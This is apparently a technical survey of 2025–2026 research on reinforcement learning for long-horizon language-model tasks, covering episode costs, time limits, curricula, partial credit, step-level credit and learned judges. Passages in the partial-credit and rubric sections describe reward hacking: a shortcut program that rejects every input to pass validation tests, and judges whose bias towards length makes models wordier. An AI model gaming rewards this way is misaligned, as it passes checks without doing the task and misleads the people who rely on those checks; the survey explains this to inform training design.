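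Although the number of updates grows quadratically, the number of attempts needed to produce them still grows exponentially unless the starting model is good. In the analysis, the model keeps trying each problem until it passes, and trains only on the successes. If it chooses the right skill half the time and recovers from half its mistakes, its pass rate on a problem with $S$ steps is $0.75^S$. A success then takes a few hundred attempts with 20 steps, but about 3 trillion with 100.

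If partly correct work passes no more often than work with more mistakes, even a high pass rate may not help. Barzilai and colleagues consider a hidden set of positions in a string of $d$ bits, each either 1 or −1. The model goes through the string choosing bits, and passes if their product equals the product of the bits at the hidden positions. Every wrong selection passes half the time, however many of its choices are right. A correct choice at one position helps only if all the other choices are correct too, so $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits.

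Each reward in this problem carries almost a full bit, because the pass rate is about one half. Each result reveals the product of the hidden bits for one string, and a program that solved these as a system of equations could usually identify the hidden set from a couple of dozen attempts. Counting bits would therefore make the problem look easy, but policy gradient training cannot solve it in practice because it uses only the average effect of each choice. Barzilai and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in the reasoning tasks that language models usually face, where wrong steps normally make a right answer less likely.

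The quality of the starting model can also determine what training converges to. In another of the paper's examples, the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. Writing 1 twice always passes, writing 2 twice passes only when the input is 1, and mixed answers always fail. If the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each position, an answer that starts with 1 passes with probability $p$, and one that starts with 2 passes with probability $(1-p)/2$. Starting with 1 is therefore better only when $p$ exceeds one third. If $p$ begins above one third, training leads to a perfect policy. If it begins lower, training makes 2 more and more likely, and the model ends up passing half the time.

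The choice of training problems also matters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is given the links of two separate chains and a starting point on one of them. It must name the last point on that chain, and the reward depends only on the final token. The paper proves that this reward can lead the network to reason its way to the answer, but only with the right training problems.

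## 2026: how models are trained on tasks that take hours

In mid-2025, it was unclear whether developers could train a model on whole tasks that take hours. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, explained his doubts in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published on Interconnects. Models were then generating 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer during training, and people were proposing episodes of 1 million to 100 million tokens.

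Lambert was slightly pessimistic. A training rule would have to assign credit to individual tokens based on one result at the end of millions of them. It would also have to use attempts by outdated versions of the model, because long attempts finish at very different times. And reinforcement learning usually needs many tries at similar problems, which are hard to arrange when each try is a scientific experiment.

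Lambert also suspected that companies had so far avoided the problem. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, generates millions of tokens per query. From OpenAI's description of the training, he inferred that reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable at the individual tasks within a long attempt, and that the rest of its performance came from prompting and a longer running time.

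### The price of a million-token attempt

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 in compute. At 100 to 1,000 attempts per environment (a task together with the software that runs and scores it), each environment would cost $10 to $1,000. A commenter on the Redwood blog thought this was 10 to 100 times too low, since a company would want about 10,000 attempts, with 100 in each of about 100 updates.

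The commenter disputed the number of attempts, not the resources each one takes. The figure of 10,000 also seems to be for a whole training run, which normally covers many environments. Thinking Machines made 32 attempts at each problem in its MATH run, and Morris and colleagues made 12 at each GSM8K problem, though harder tasks may need more.

Measurements from Baidu support the low end of Greenblatt's price range for small models. Zhu and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on software tasks, using 32 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each update used 512 attempts and took 1,597 seconds for the smaller model and 2,353 for the larger, or about 100 and 147 chip-seconds per attempt. At $4 per chip-hour, an attempt costs 11 cents with the smaller model and 16 cents with the larger.

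An attempt that writes a million tokens costs more. The estimate below assumes the agent takes 500 steps and trims its record of the work to an average of 100,000 tokens, so it rereads 50 million tokens in total. Rereading is cheap per token because the chips can store and reuse most of the earlier computation. The prices are assumptions for a mid-sized model.

| Part of the attempt | Assumption | Cost |
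|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1 million tokens at $3 per million | $3.00 |
| Rereading | 50 million tokens at $0.06 per million | $3.00 |
| Training on the attempt | A quarter of the cost of writing and rereading | $1.50 |
| Total | | $7.50 |

Without trimming, the record would average about 500,000 tokens and rereading it would cost $15, so trimming the record can affect the total cost more than the price of writing does. Tools can also cost more than the model. Running experiments for six hours on a chip that rents for $2 an hour adds $12.

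The total for a run depends mainly on the number of attempts. The last column below assumes a frontier model that costs ten times as much.

| Attempts | At $7.50 each | At $75 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Greenblatt's upper figure for one environment) | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| 10,000 (the commenter's figure) | $75,000 | $750,000 |
| 102,400 (as for each compressed update) | $768,000 | $7.7 million |
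| 5.3 million (as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | $40 million | $400 million |

Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025, and the largest figure in the table is 1.3 percent of that. He also thought a company could reasonably spend about as much on creating an environment as on the compute for training in it, and he calculated that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. At these prices, a million-token attempt is affordable unless long tasks need far more attempts than short ones.

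### Waiting for results

Buying more chips allows more attempts per update, but it doesn't make each attempt shorter. If each attempt lasts 12 hours and the developer waits for a full batch before every update, 100 updates take 50 days, and the 10,400 updates of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take 14 years. Within an attempt, generating a million tokens at 100 tokens per second takes 2.8 hours, and compiling code or running experiments adds to that.

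Developers can avoid the wait by updating the model while attempts are still running. With an update every 27 minutes, as in the smaller of the two Baidu runs, the model would change about 27 times during a 12-hour attempt. Different versions of the model would then have written different parts of the attempt, but the policy-gradient formula assumes that the current model wrote every token. Lambert described this problem of outdated attempts.

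The length of an attempt also depends on how good the model is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of operations a task requires from the number an agent performs, and notes that repeated failures can turn 20 operations into 80. As a model learns to avoid those failures, its training becomes faster and cheaper.

### KLong and the six-hour limit

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) is one of the most direct attempts to train a model on very long tasks. The team trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning research. The model reads a paper and writes code to repeat its experiments, and another model scores the code against a detailed list of requirements. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which the team considered too long for reinforcement learning on complete tasks.

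The team first trained its model to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude made thousands of attempts at reproducing papers, and the team trained the model on the good ones by next-token prediction. The attempts were too long for the model to process at once, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece started with the task and the part of the attempt in which Claude read the paper, followed by a stretch of the later work.

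During reinforcement learning, the team limited attempts to two hours at first, then four, then six. They cut these attempts into pieces in the same way. The advantage of a piece was its score from the judging model minus the average score of all pieces from attempts at that task.

| Stage of training | Average score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| Imitation of Claude's attempts | 55.92 |
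| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

PaperBench is a set of 20 papers with requirements that their original authors helped write. The final model scored higher than GPT-5 (52.31) but not Claude 4.5 Sonnet (69.75). Imitation accounted for 72 percent of the improvement. It also taught the model to work longer, extending the average attempt from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours.

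Reinforcement learning therefore helped on attempts lasting hours, but these results are weak evidence about pass-or-fail rewards. The judge gave a graded score, so an attempt stopped after two hours could still earn some reward for an unfinished reproduction. Each stage also continued from the one before it, so we can't tell how much of the last gain came from the longer limit and how much from additional training.

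Gains on other tasks were small. Compared with the imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised the number of solved issues in SWE-bench Verified from 304 to 314 out of 500, and solved tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard from 7 to 8 out of 48. Differences that small could be due to chance. On a set of 300 security tasks, the number solved rose from 15 to 23.

Most attempts started together and, because of the time limit, stopped together, so hundreds of scoring requests reached the judge at once. The machines that ran the agent then sat idle until the judge had finished. Liu and colleagues used the idle machines to start attempts for the next update, and carried any unfinished ones over to the update after that.

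### Matching the limit to the model

KLong's designers chose the time limits in advance. A limit that is too short stops attempts that would have succeeded, and one that is too long wastes compute on unproductive steps. Long limits can also make training unstable. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, found that lengthening tasks alone was enough to destabilise training, because the model had trouble finding successes and assigning credit for them.

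In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) set the limit on turns according to the model's own successes. They first trained separate models with fixed limits between 10 and 80 turns on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email and shopping. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from about 17 percent at 10 turns to about 60 percent at 30. Limits between 30 and 60 turns gave similar results, though the longer ones took more compute.

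Their method records the lengths of the last 100 successful attempts and finds the length $P_{90}$ that 90 percent of them did not exceed. After each update, it changes the limit $K$ according to

$$K_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,K + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10).$$

If the limit is 50 turns and 90 percent of recent successes took 22 or fewer, the new limit is 48.2, and it keeps falling towards 32. The 10 turns above 22 leave room for harder tasks.

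| Limit on turns during training | AppWorld success, 7B model | AppWorld success, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21% | 57% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31% | 66% |
| Rising on a schedule from 10 to 50 | 36% | 68% |
| Set by recent successes | 39% | 78% |

The adaptive limit also used up to 25 percent fewer tokens per update than the fixed limit of 50. That saving is useful but far smaller than the differences in information per token that Ord calculated. These tasks also allow at most 50 turns, while KLong's attempts averaged 733 after imitation training.

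The rule would adjust slowly on much longer tasks. No success can be longer than the current limit, so with these settings the limit can grow by only about one turn per update. Going from 15 turns to 733 would take more than 700 updates. Zhang and colleagues also leave the limit unchanged when there are too few successes to measure.

### Starting partway through

A developer can also change where an attempt starts, rather than when it stops. Zhu and colleagues did this to keep pass rates near one half, where a pass-or-fail reward has the highest entropy. A group of eight attempts also gives 16 pairs of a pass and a failure to compare when four pass, but only seven when one passes.

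When only one or two of the eight attempts pass, the method saves the opening part of a successful attempt and has the model make new attempts from where that part ends. When six or seven pass, it uses the opening part of a failed attempt instead, which makes the task harder. On software tasks, the method recreates the starting point by rerunning the saved commands. The model trains only on the tokens it writes after that point. If the new attempts pass too often or too rarely, the method adjusts how much of the saved attempt it replays.

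Starting the model partway through a successful attempt can remove most of the difficulty of a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, so it passes on about 1 percent of its attempts. If it starts after the first 17 steps of a successful attempt, it has three steps left and passes 51 percent of the time.

On SWE-bench Verified, the 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, or 2.01 times as fast. Its best score was 29.5 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for ordinary training. The 32-billion-parameter model reached roughly the ordinary method's best score 1.55 times as fast. Most of the time saved came from needing fewer updates. Each update was also 10 to 14 percent faster, because running saved commands is quicker than having the model write them again. The comparison used one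 training run per method for each model, so it doesn't show how much the speedup would vary between runs.

Making easy tasks harder was important. In a mathematics test with a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed 211 updates to reach its best training score. Helping the model only with hard problems reduced that to 186 updates, and also making easy problems harder reduced it to 110.

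Replaying still requires the model to succeed sometimes. If all eight attempts fail, the system has no successful beginning to save, and it discards the group. For a task that the model passes once in a million attempts, a developer needs an easier version of the task or a success from another source, such as the attempts by Claude that KLong learned from.

### How reliable steps add up

The cheapest solution would be to avoid long episodes altogether and train on short tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and any mistake fails the task. The model completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ gives the length of task it can complete at that rate:

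$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain why a small gain in accuracy on short tasks can let a model complete much longer ones. At high accuracy, a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete tasks ten times as long.

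Under these assumptions, training on single steps would also provide more information for the same amount of work. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, a pass-or-fail reward for one step carries 0.011 bits. A reward for a 693-step task carries one bit, which is 0.0014 bits per step, or about an eighth as much.

The assumptions often fail, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, yet Qwen3-32B's chance of having made no mistake fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn would give the same result, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first turn was much higher than that.

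Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers edited the record to include more wrong totals, even large models made more errors on later turns. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not. In another test, the team measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 additions. But a model doesn't have to add a list in order, so this task may be easier than a long project in which each step depends on the last.

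### From short problems to chains

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on short problems is enough. They joined GSM8K word problems into chains, so that the answer to one problem supplied a number for the next. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8 percent of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5 percent of two-problem chains and 56.7 percent of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1 and 20.1 percent.

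The team then compared four ways of training with the same amount of compute. The only reward was for the final answer.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
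| Each length in turn, from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems barely helped with chains, probably because the model also had to keep track of intermediate answers, which it couldn't learn from single problems. Training only on chains of five failed because so few attempts passed. Training on gradually longer chains avoided both problems. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6 percent of four-problem chains, compared with 6.7 percent before, so it had more successes to learn from at the next stage. Training on a random mixture of the same lengths did surprisingly poorly, though that result may depend on the training settings.

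The final model also solved some chains longer than any it had trained on. It solved 2.2 percent of eight-problem chains, while the original model solved none. The final model remained ahead when both models had 128 tries at each chain. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model something new, rather than making it more consistent at what it could already do.

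They also proved that, in a simplified setting, training directly on a task of $H$ steps needs a batch of attempts that grows exponentially with $H$. If the model instead masters each task length before moving to the next, the batch needs to grow only in proportion to $H$. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that a developer can score every shorter version of the task.

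Training in stages saves many tokens on the task of 20 steps, where each step takes 50,000 tokens and the model has a 50 percent chance of passing each new step. To pass the whole task half the time, the model has to get each step right about 96.6 percent of the time. If it reaches that level on the earlier steps before each new one is added, at least a quarter of its attempts pass at the start of every stage. With 1,000 attempts per stage, training takes 10.5 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the trillion it would take on average to see one success on the whole task without stages. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but even 10,000 attempts per stage would take only about a tenth of the trillion. The longest six stages use half of the tokens, so this approach also needs long episodes, but far fewer of them.

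### When training on short tasks carries over

Agents that use tools show similar gains. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on tasks that combined services such as flights, hotels and restaurants. The average task grew from about five tool calls to nearly 14 during training, and the reward depended only on the result. After training on tasks of up to 14 calls, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also did better on tasks of 16 to 28 calls, but a model with 1.7 billion parameters got worse on these longer tasks late in training.

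In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), Kim's team found that shortening the horizon during training helped models with longer versions of the same tasks, an effect they call horizon generalisation. One way to shorten the horizon is to combine several small actions into a larger one.

Skills learned on short tasks can also fail to carry over to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to process tables in four actions, using correct examples rather than reinforcement learning. The model completed all 20 test tasks that took four actions, 5 of 20 that took eight, and none of 20 that took sixteen. A model trained on sixteen-action tasks completed 17 of 20.

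The model that had trained on four actions could carry out the steps of a longer task. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next action, it completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-action tasks. The longer tasks had filled its view with old tables that it had never learned to ignore. Hiding them also showed the model which tables mattered, so the result overstates what it could do by itself. But the result suggests that developers can sometimes make a long task manageable by changing what the model sees, without training on longer episodes.

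Longer training examples don't always help. Nie and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. After training only on short tasks, it completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks but 5 of 30 at long ones. Training on a mixture of lengths made it better at choosing the right next action, but it completed only 27 of 90 attempts overall, compared with 46 after training on short tasks alone. The long tasks covered different subjects from the short ones, so length may not explain these results.

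Models can learn to work for too long. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a model trained on the longest examples solved a text-editing task in three of eight attempts, averaging 23 rounds. A model trained on examples half as long solved it in five of eight, averaging 13 rounds. On another task, the first model often wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw.

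## 2026: what partial credit and step scores recover

Developers can shorten long episodes or start them closer to the end, but they can also collect more feedback from each one. Partial credit gives the final score more than two levels, and process rewards score the individual steps. These methods usually leave most of the gap in bits between reinforcement learning and pretraining, but they can enable a model to learn a task it otherwise wouldn't.

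### Twenty tests on a million-token task

A score with $k$ levels carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. A set of $m$ separate pass-or-fail checks carries at most $m$ bits, and less if the checks tend to pass or fail together.

Suppose an agent writes a million tokens on a coding task, and 20 tests then check the program. Half the time the program crashes at startup and fails them all. Otherwise it passes each test 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The last column compares the result with Ord's estimate of 3 million bits for a million tokens of text.

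| What the developer records | Most bits possible | Bits in this example | Text carries more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all 20 tests passed | 1 | 0.33 | 9 million |
| The number of tests passed | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 million |
| The result of each test | 20 | 5.7 | 530,000 |

Any one of these tests alone would carry 0.99 bits, but all 20 together carry only 5.7 bits because a crash determines all their results at once. If a model learns only 0.04 bits from each token of text, the last factor falls to about 7,000, which is still large.

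The separate test results also help only if the training rule uses them separately. GRPO scales the whole attempt by one number, so if a developer adds up the test results, the total carries at most 2.2 bits.

### When nothing passes

Partial credit is worth much more on tasks that the model almost never completes. Suppose the program never crashes but passes each test only half the time. All 20 tests then pass about once in a million attempts, as in the earlier task of 20 steps. A pass-or-fail reward carries about 0.00002 bits, while the number of tests passed carries 3.2 bits, about 160,000 times as much.

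Text's advantage over the reward then falls from a factor of 150 billion to just under a million. Partial credit removes the part of the gap caused by the rarity of success, but the part caused by the length of the episode remains. Removing the first part matters more for training. With a pass-or-fail reward, nearly every GRPO group would contain only failures, whereas with partial credit the scores differ within almost every group.

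Step scores also give evidence closer to each action, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, as in Emadi's analysis of checkpoints.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong approach. Suppose 12 of the 20 tests check that the program rejects malformed input. A program that rejects every input passes those 12, while a sensible but unfinished program might pass eight. If one attempt in a group of eight takes this shortcut and the other seven are unfinished, GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of about +2.65. A single complete success among seven failures would get the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which discards the size of the difference. To pass all 20 tests, the model then has to give up the shortcut and lose points at first.

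### Four rewards for a travel planner

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent plans a trip using six tools, such as a flight search, and a program checks the plan. Some checks cover common sense, including whether the plan is consistent and factual, and others cover the user's requirements, such as a budget. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

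The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 1,198 successful attempts by a DeepSeek model, which averaged 10,300 tokens. They then trained each model with GRPO on 1,000 requests, changing only the reward:

- The pass-or-fail reward gave a point only for a successful plan.
- The category reward gave one point for passing all the common-sense checks, one for meeting all the user's requirements, and another for doing both. The total could only be 0, 1 or 3, so it carried at most 1.6 bits.
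- The detailed reward added the share of checks passed in each category.
- The staged reward started as the detailed one and changed to pass or fail during training.

| Reward | Success, 1.5B model | Success, 3B model | Success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Pass or fail | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Category | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Detailed | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
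| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The staged reward did best with the two smaller models and worst with the largest, for which the detailed reward did best. Wu and colleagues conclude that feedback on outcomes alone is not enough, because the pass-or-fail reward never did best. But the pass-or-fail reward scored only 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best reward at each size. With 1,000 test requests, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

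Fine-tuning probably explains why partial credit added so little. Before fine-tuning, even the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 0.1 percent of requests, so it would have learned almost nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. Afterwards, if the training requests were about as hard as the test requests, 44 percent of the smallest model's groups of eight attempts included at least one success, as did 83 percent of the largest model's.

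Partial credit did not make up for badly chosen tasks either. With the staged reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of only 25.9 percent when trained on hard requests alone, 45.3 percent when trained on easy ones, and 49.9 percent when trained on a mixture. For the smallest model, the training algorithm mattered more than the reward. With the category reward, an algorithm that starts extra branches where the model is uncertain raised the smallest model's success rate from 30.1 to 37.5 percent, though it did worse than GRPO on the largest model.

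The detailed reward hurt performance outside travel planning. Wu and colleagues tested the models on seven sets of questions that the models could answer by searching Wikipedia. After training with the detailed reward, the largest model's average accuracy fell from 41.9 to 36.7 percent, while the category reward raised it slightly to 42.9. The researchers attribute the loss to overly dense rewards, which they think made the model fit the travel task's format too closely. Density can't be the whole explanation, since the pass-or-fail reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7 percent.

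### Comparing actions from the same situation

All four rewards in the travel study scored only the whole attempt, which left credit assignment as hard as before. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, a method that distinguishes useful actions from mistakes with little extra compute. When a model makes eight attempts at the same task, it often reaches the same situation more than once. GiGPO finds these repeats and compares what happened after each action taken there.

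In one of the paper's examples, two attempts reach the same page of results on a shopping site. In the first, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In the second, it clicks to the next page and eventually fails. GiGPO discounts each reward by the number of steps until it arrives. Suppose the discount is 0.95 per step. If the wrong click comes four steps before the reward, its return is 0.81, and if the right click comes two steps before, its return is 0.90. The click to the next page has a return of zero. Subtracting the average return gives advantages of +0.24 for the wrong click, +0.33 for the right click and −0.57 for the click to the next page.

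GiGPO adds this step advantage to the GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. In this example, the wrong click still gets positive credit, but less than the right one.

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop is the simulated shopping site. The figures are success rates averaged over three runs. Removing either the step advantage or the whole-attempt advantage lowered performance substantially.

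GiGPO achieved these gains without extra attempts or extra information from the reward. It computes every step advantage from the same eight final results, which together carry at most eight bits, so the improvement comes entirely from better credit assignment.

Exact repeats are common in a small simulated world such as ALFWorld, where more than 65 percent of situations recurred. They would be much rarer in a large software project, where every edit changes the files. Step comparisons are also noisy, because the same action may lead to success in one attempt and failure in another for reasons unrelated to the action.

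Later methods try to reduce this noise. *BLPO* (2026) pools the results of identical actions so that different continuations can't give the same action conflicting credit. Without the pooling, its success rate on WebShop fell from 74.0 to 66.2 percent. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes step credit and whole-attempt credit, setting the proportions for each decision by how improbable the model's own response was. The system has already calculated the probabilities this requires, so the method adds negligible computation.

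### Progress towards a known answer

A developer who knows the right answer can score each step without waiting for situations to repeat. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) applied this idea to agents that answer difficult questions by searching through documents. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates the probability of the right answer given the record so far. A search that finds useful evidence should raise that probability.

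Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the right answer after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the basic score for the next tool call is

$$\delta_k = \ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Halving the gap earns 0.69 wherever it happens. The ratio matters because a drop of 0.1 is hardly any progress when the gap is 5.1, but removes half of the remaining uncertainty when the gap is 0.2.

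Suppose the gap starts at 4. A search lowers it to 2, a repeat of the same search leaves it there, and opening a document lowers it to 0.5. The scores are 0.69, 0 and 1.39, for a total of 2.08. The total would be the same without the repeated search, because it depends only on the first and last gaps. A fixed bonus for every relevant search would reward an agent for repeating searches.

But a search often returns only a link, and the agent sees the evidence only after opening it. Tao and colleagues therefore credit each call with a weighted average of the progress over the next few calls. They also add part of the final result to the last few calls' scores. Both changes improve credit for actions with delayed effects but remove the exact guarantee against padding.

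On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions with a closed collection of web pages, training with TRACE raised Qwen3-4B's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. In an ablation, GRPO with only the final reward reached 30.0, and adding turn credit raised the score to 35.5. If both runs started from Qwen3-4B, as the matching final scores suggest, the final reward alone accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. Tao and colleagues also report that training with turn credit improved earlier and converged faster.

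Once the attempt is fixed, all the scores depend on a single unknown, the right answer, so a score at every turn doesn't necessarily add new information at every turn. If the answer is one of a million equally likely names, all the scores for that question together carry at most 20 bits, whether the agent makes ten tool calls or a hundred. That is still more than a pass-or-fail reward provides, and it arrives close to the actions it concerns.

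The scores also measure how predictable the answer has become, which isn't quite the same as progress. A page that lists hundreds of candidates might make the right name more probable without helping the agent identify it. TRACE limits this risk by keeping the final result in the advantage for every token. The method also needs one known answer, but a software task may have many correct solutions.

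### Feedback the agent can read

Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, kept the pass-or-fail reward but gave the agent two kinds of extra text during an attempt. Action guidance suggests the next action, such as entering the laboratory. Observation enrichment describes the situation in more detail. For example, after the agent connects a wire, the text adds that one end of a battery remains unpowered.

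In ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 3.9 percent of tasks before training. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 27 percent of the time. With guidance, the model succeeds more often, so more groups produce an update. Its attempts also include sensible actions it would rarely have tried alone.

Guidance worked best early in an attempt and early in training, and enrichment worked best later. Yuan and colleagues therefore used guidance for the first 100 updates and enrichment for the next 100, adding the extra text at random about half the time. They tested the models on separate tasks without the extra text.

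Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, the average score on ScienceWorld and a set of tool-use tasks was 2.82 points higher than with ordinary training. On ScienceWorld alone, Qwen3-4B's success rate with GRPO rose from 28.9 to 34.4 percent. The published scores are the highest from evaluations run every five updates, so small differences are less certain.

Some abilities were worse after training with the extra text than after ordinary training. When requests left out essential information that the agent should have asked for, one 4-billion-parameter model scored 34 percent with the extra text and 41 percent without it. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the guidance made the agent too willing to follow cues. They also found that all the attempts in a group should get consistent feedback, because otherwise GRPO may credit the model's actions for a success that was due to a better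 hint.

### Rubrics and learned judges

When no program can check the intermediate work, another model can score it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. KLong's judge applied a rubric to the finished code. *TRCA* (August 2026) applies one within the episode, to each transition, meaning an action and the change that follows it.

Rubric scores for each step can provide more information as the episode gets longer. If an agent takes 500 steps in a million tokens and a judge gives each step one of five scores, the scores carry at most 1,161 bits. A million tokens of text would carry about 2,600 times that maximum at 3 bits per token, or 34 times at 0.04 bits. If the number of tokens per step stays the same, the maximum per token stays constant on longer tasks, while for a single final score it shrinks.

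The true amount is probably much lower, because many steps are routine and a good judge's scores for them are easy to predict. The information also comes from the judge, so it includes the judge's mistakes. If a judge gives long explanations higher scores, those scores will carry many bits about length, and training will make the model wordier. DeepSeek wanted to avoid this kind of reward hacking.

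In September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues showed in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a judge can learn to score steps without being given any step labels. They gave a model a finished solution and had it reason about the solution, label each step as right or wrong, and predict whether the final answer was correct. The reward was 1 if that prediction was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model had labeled the steps.

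The researchers trained the judge on about 3,200 mathematics solutions and tested it on ProcessBench, where it had to find the first mistake in a solution or report that there was none. The maximum F1 score is 100.

| Judge | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained as a judge | None | 60.3 |
| The same model after training by Fan and colleagues | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
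| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Repeated completion and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 79.4 |

The outcome labels carried at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about the size of the smallest compressed updates for other skills. As with those skills, the model probably already had most of the ability. When Fan and colleagues had a related model give its labels without reasoning first, the same kind of training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with reasoning.

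They also derived a lower bound on what the judge's reasoning must contain. Let $D$ be the true outcome of a solution, $Y$ the true labels of its steps, $R$ what the judge can tell before it starts to reason, and $Z$ its written reasoning. If the judge predicts the outcome wrongly with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before any reasoning. The second reflects the judge's errors, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would still be to someone who knew which steps were right. Suppose the two possible outcomes are equally likely at the start, the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the third term is 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps.

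This bound is at most one bit per solution, but finding the first mistake among ten steps can take about 3.5 bits. So the bound shows that a good judge of outcomes must pick up some information about the steps, but it doesn't explain how the trained judge became so good at locating mistakes.

The method worked less well on agents' attempts. The three judges that Fan and colleagues trained for this improved by 2.5 to 5.4 points at finding an agent's first error, but the best found it only 49.1 percent of the time. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, without taking any clearly wrong step. This makes the third term in the bound large.

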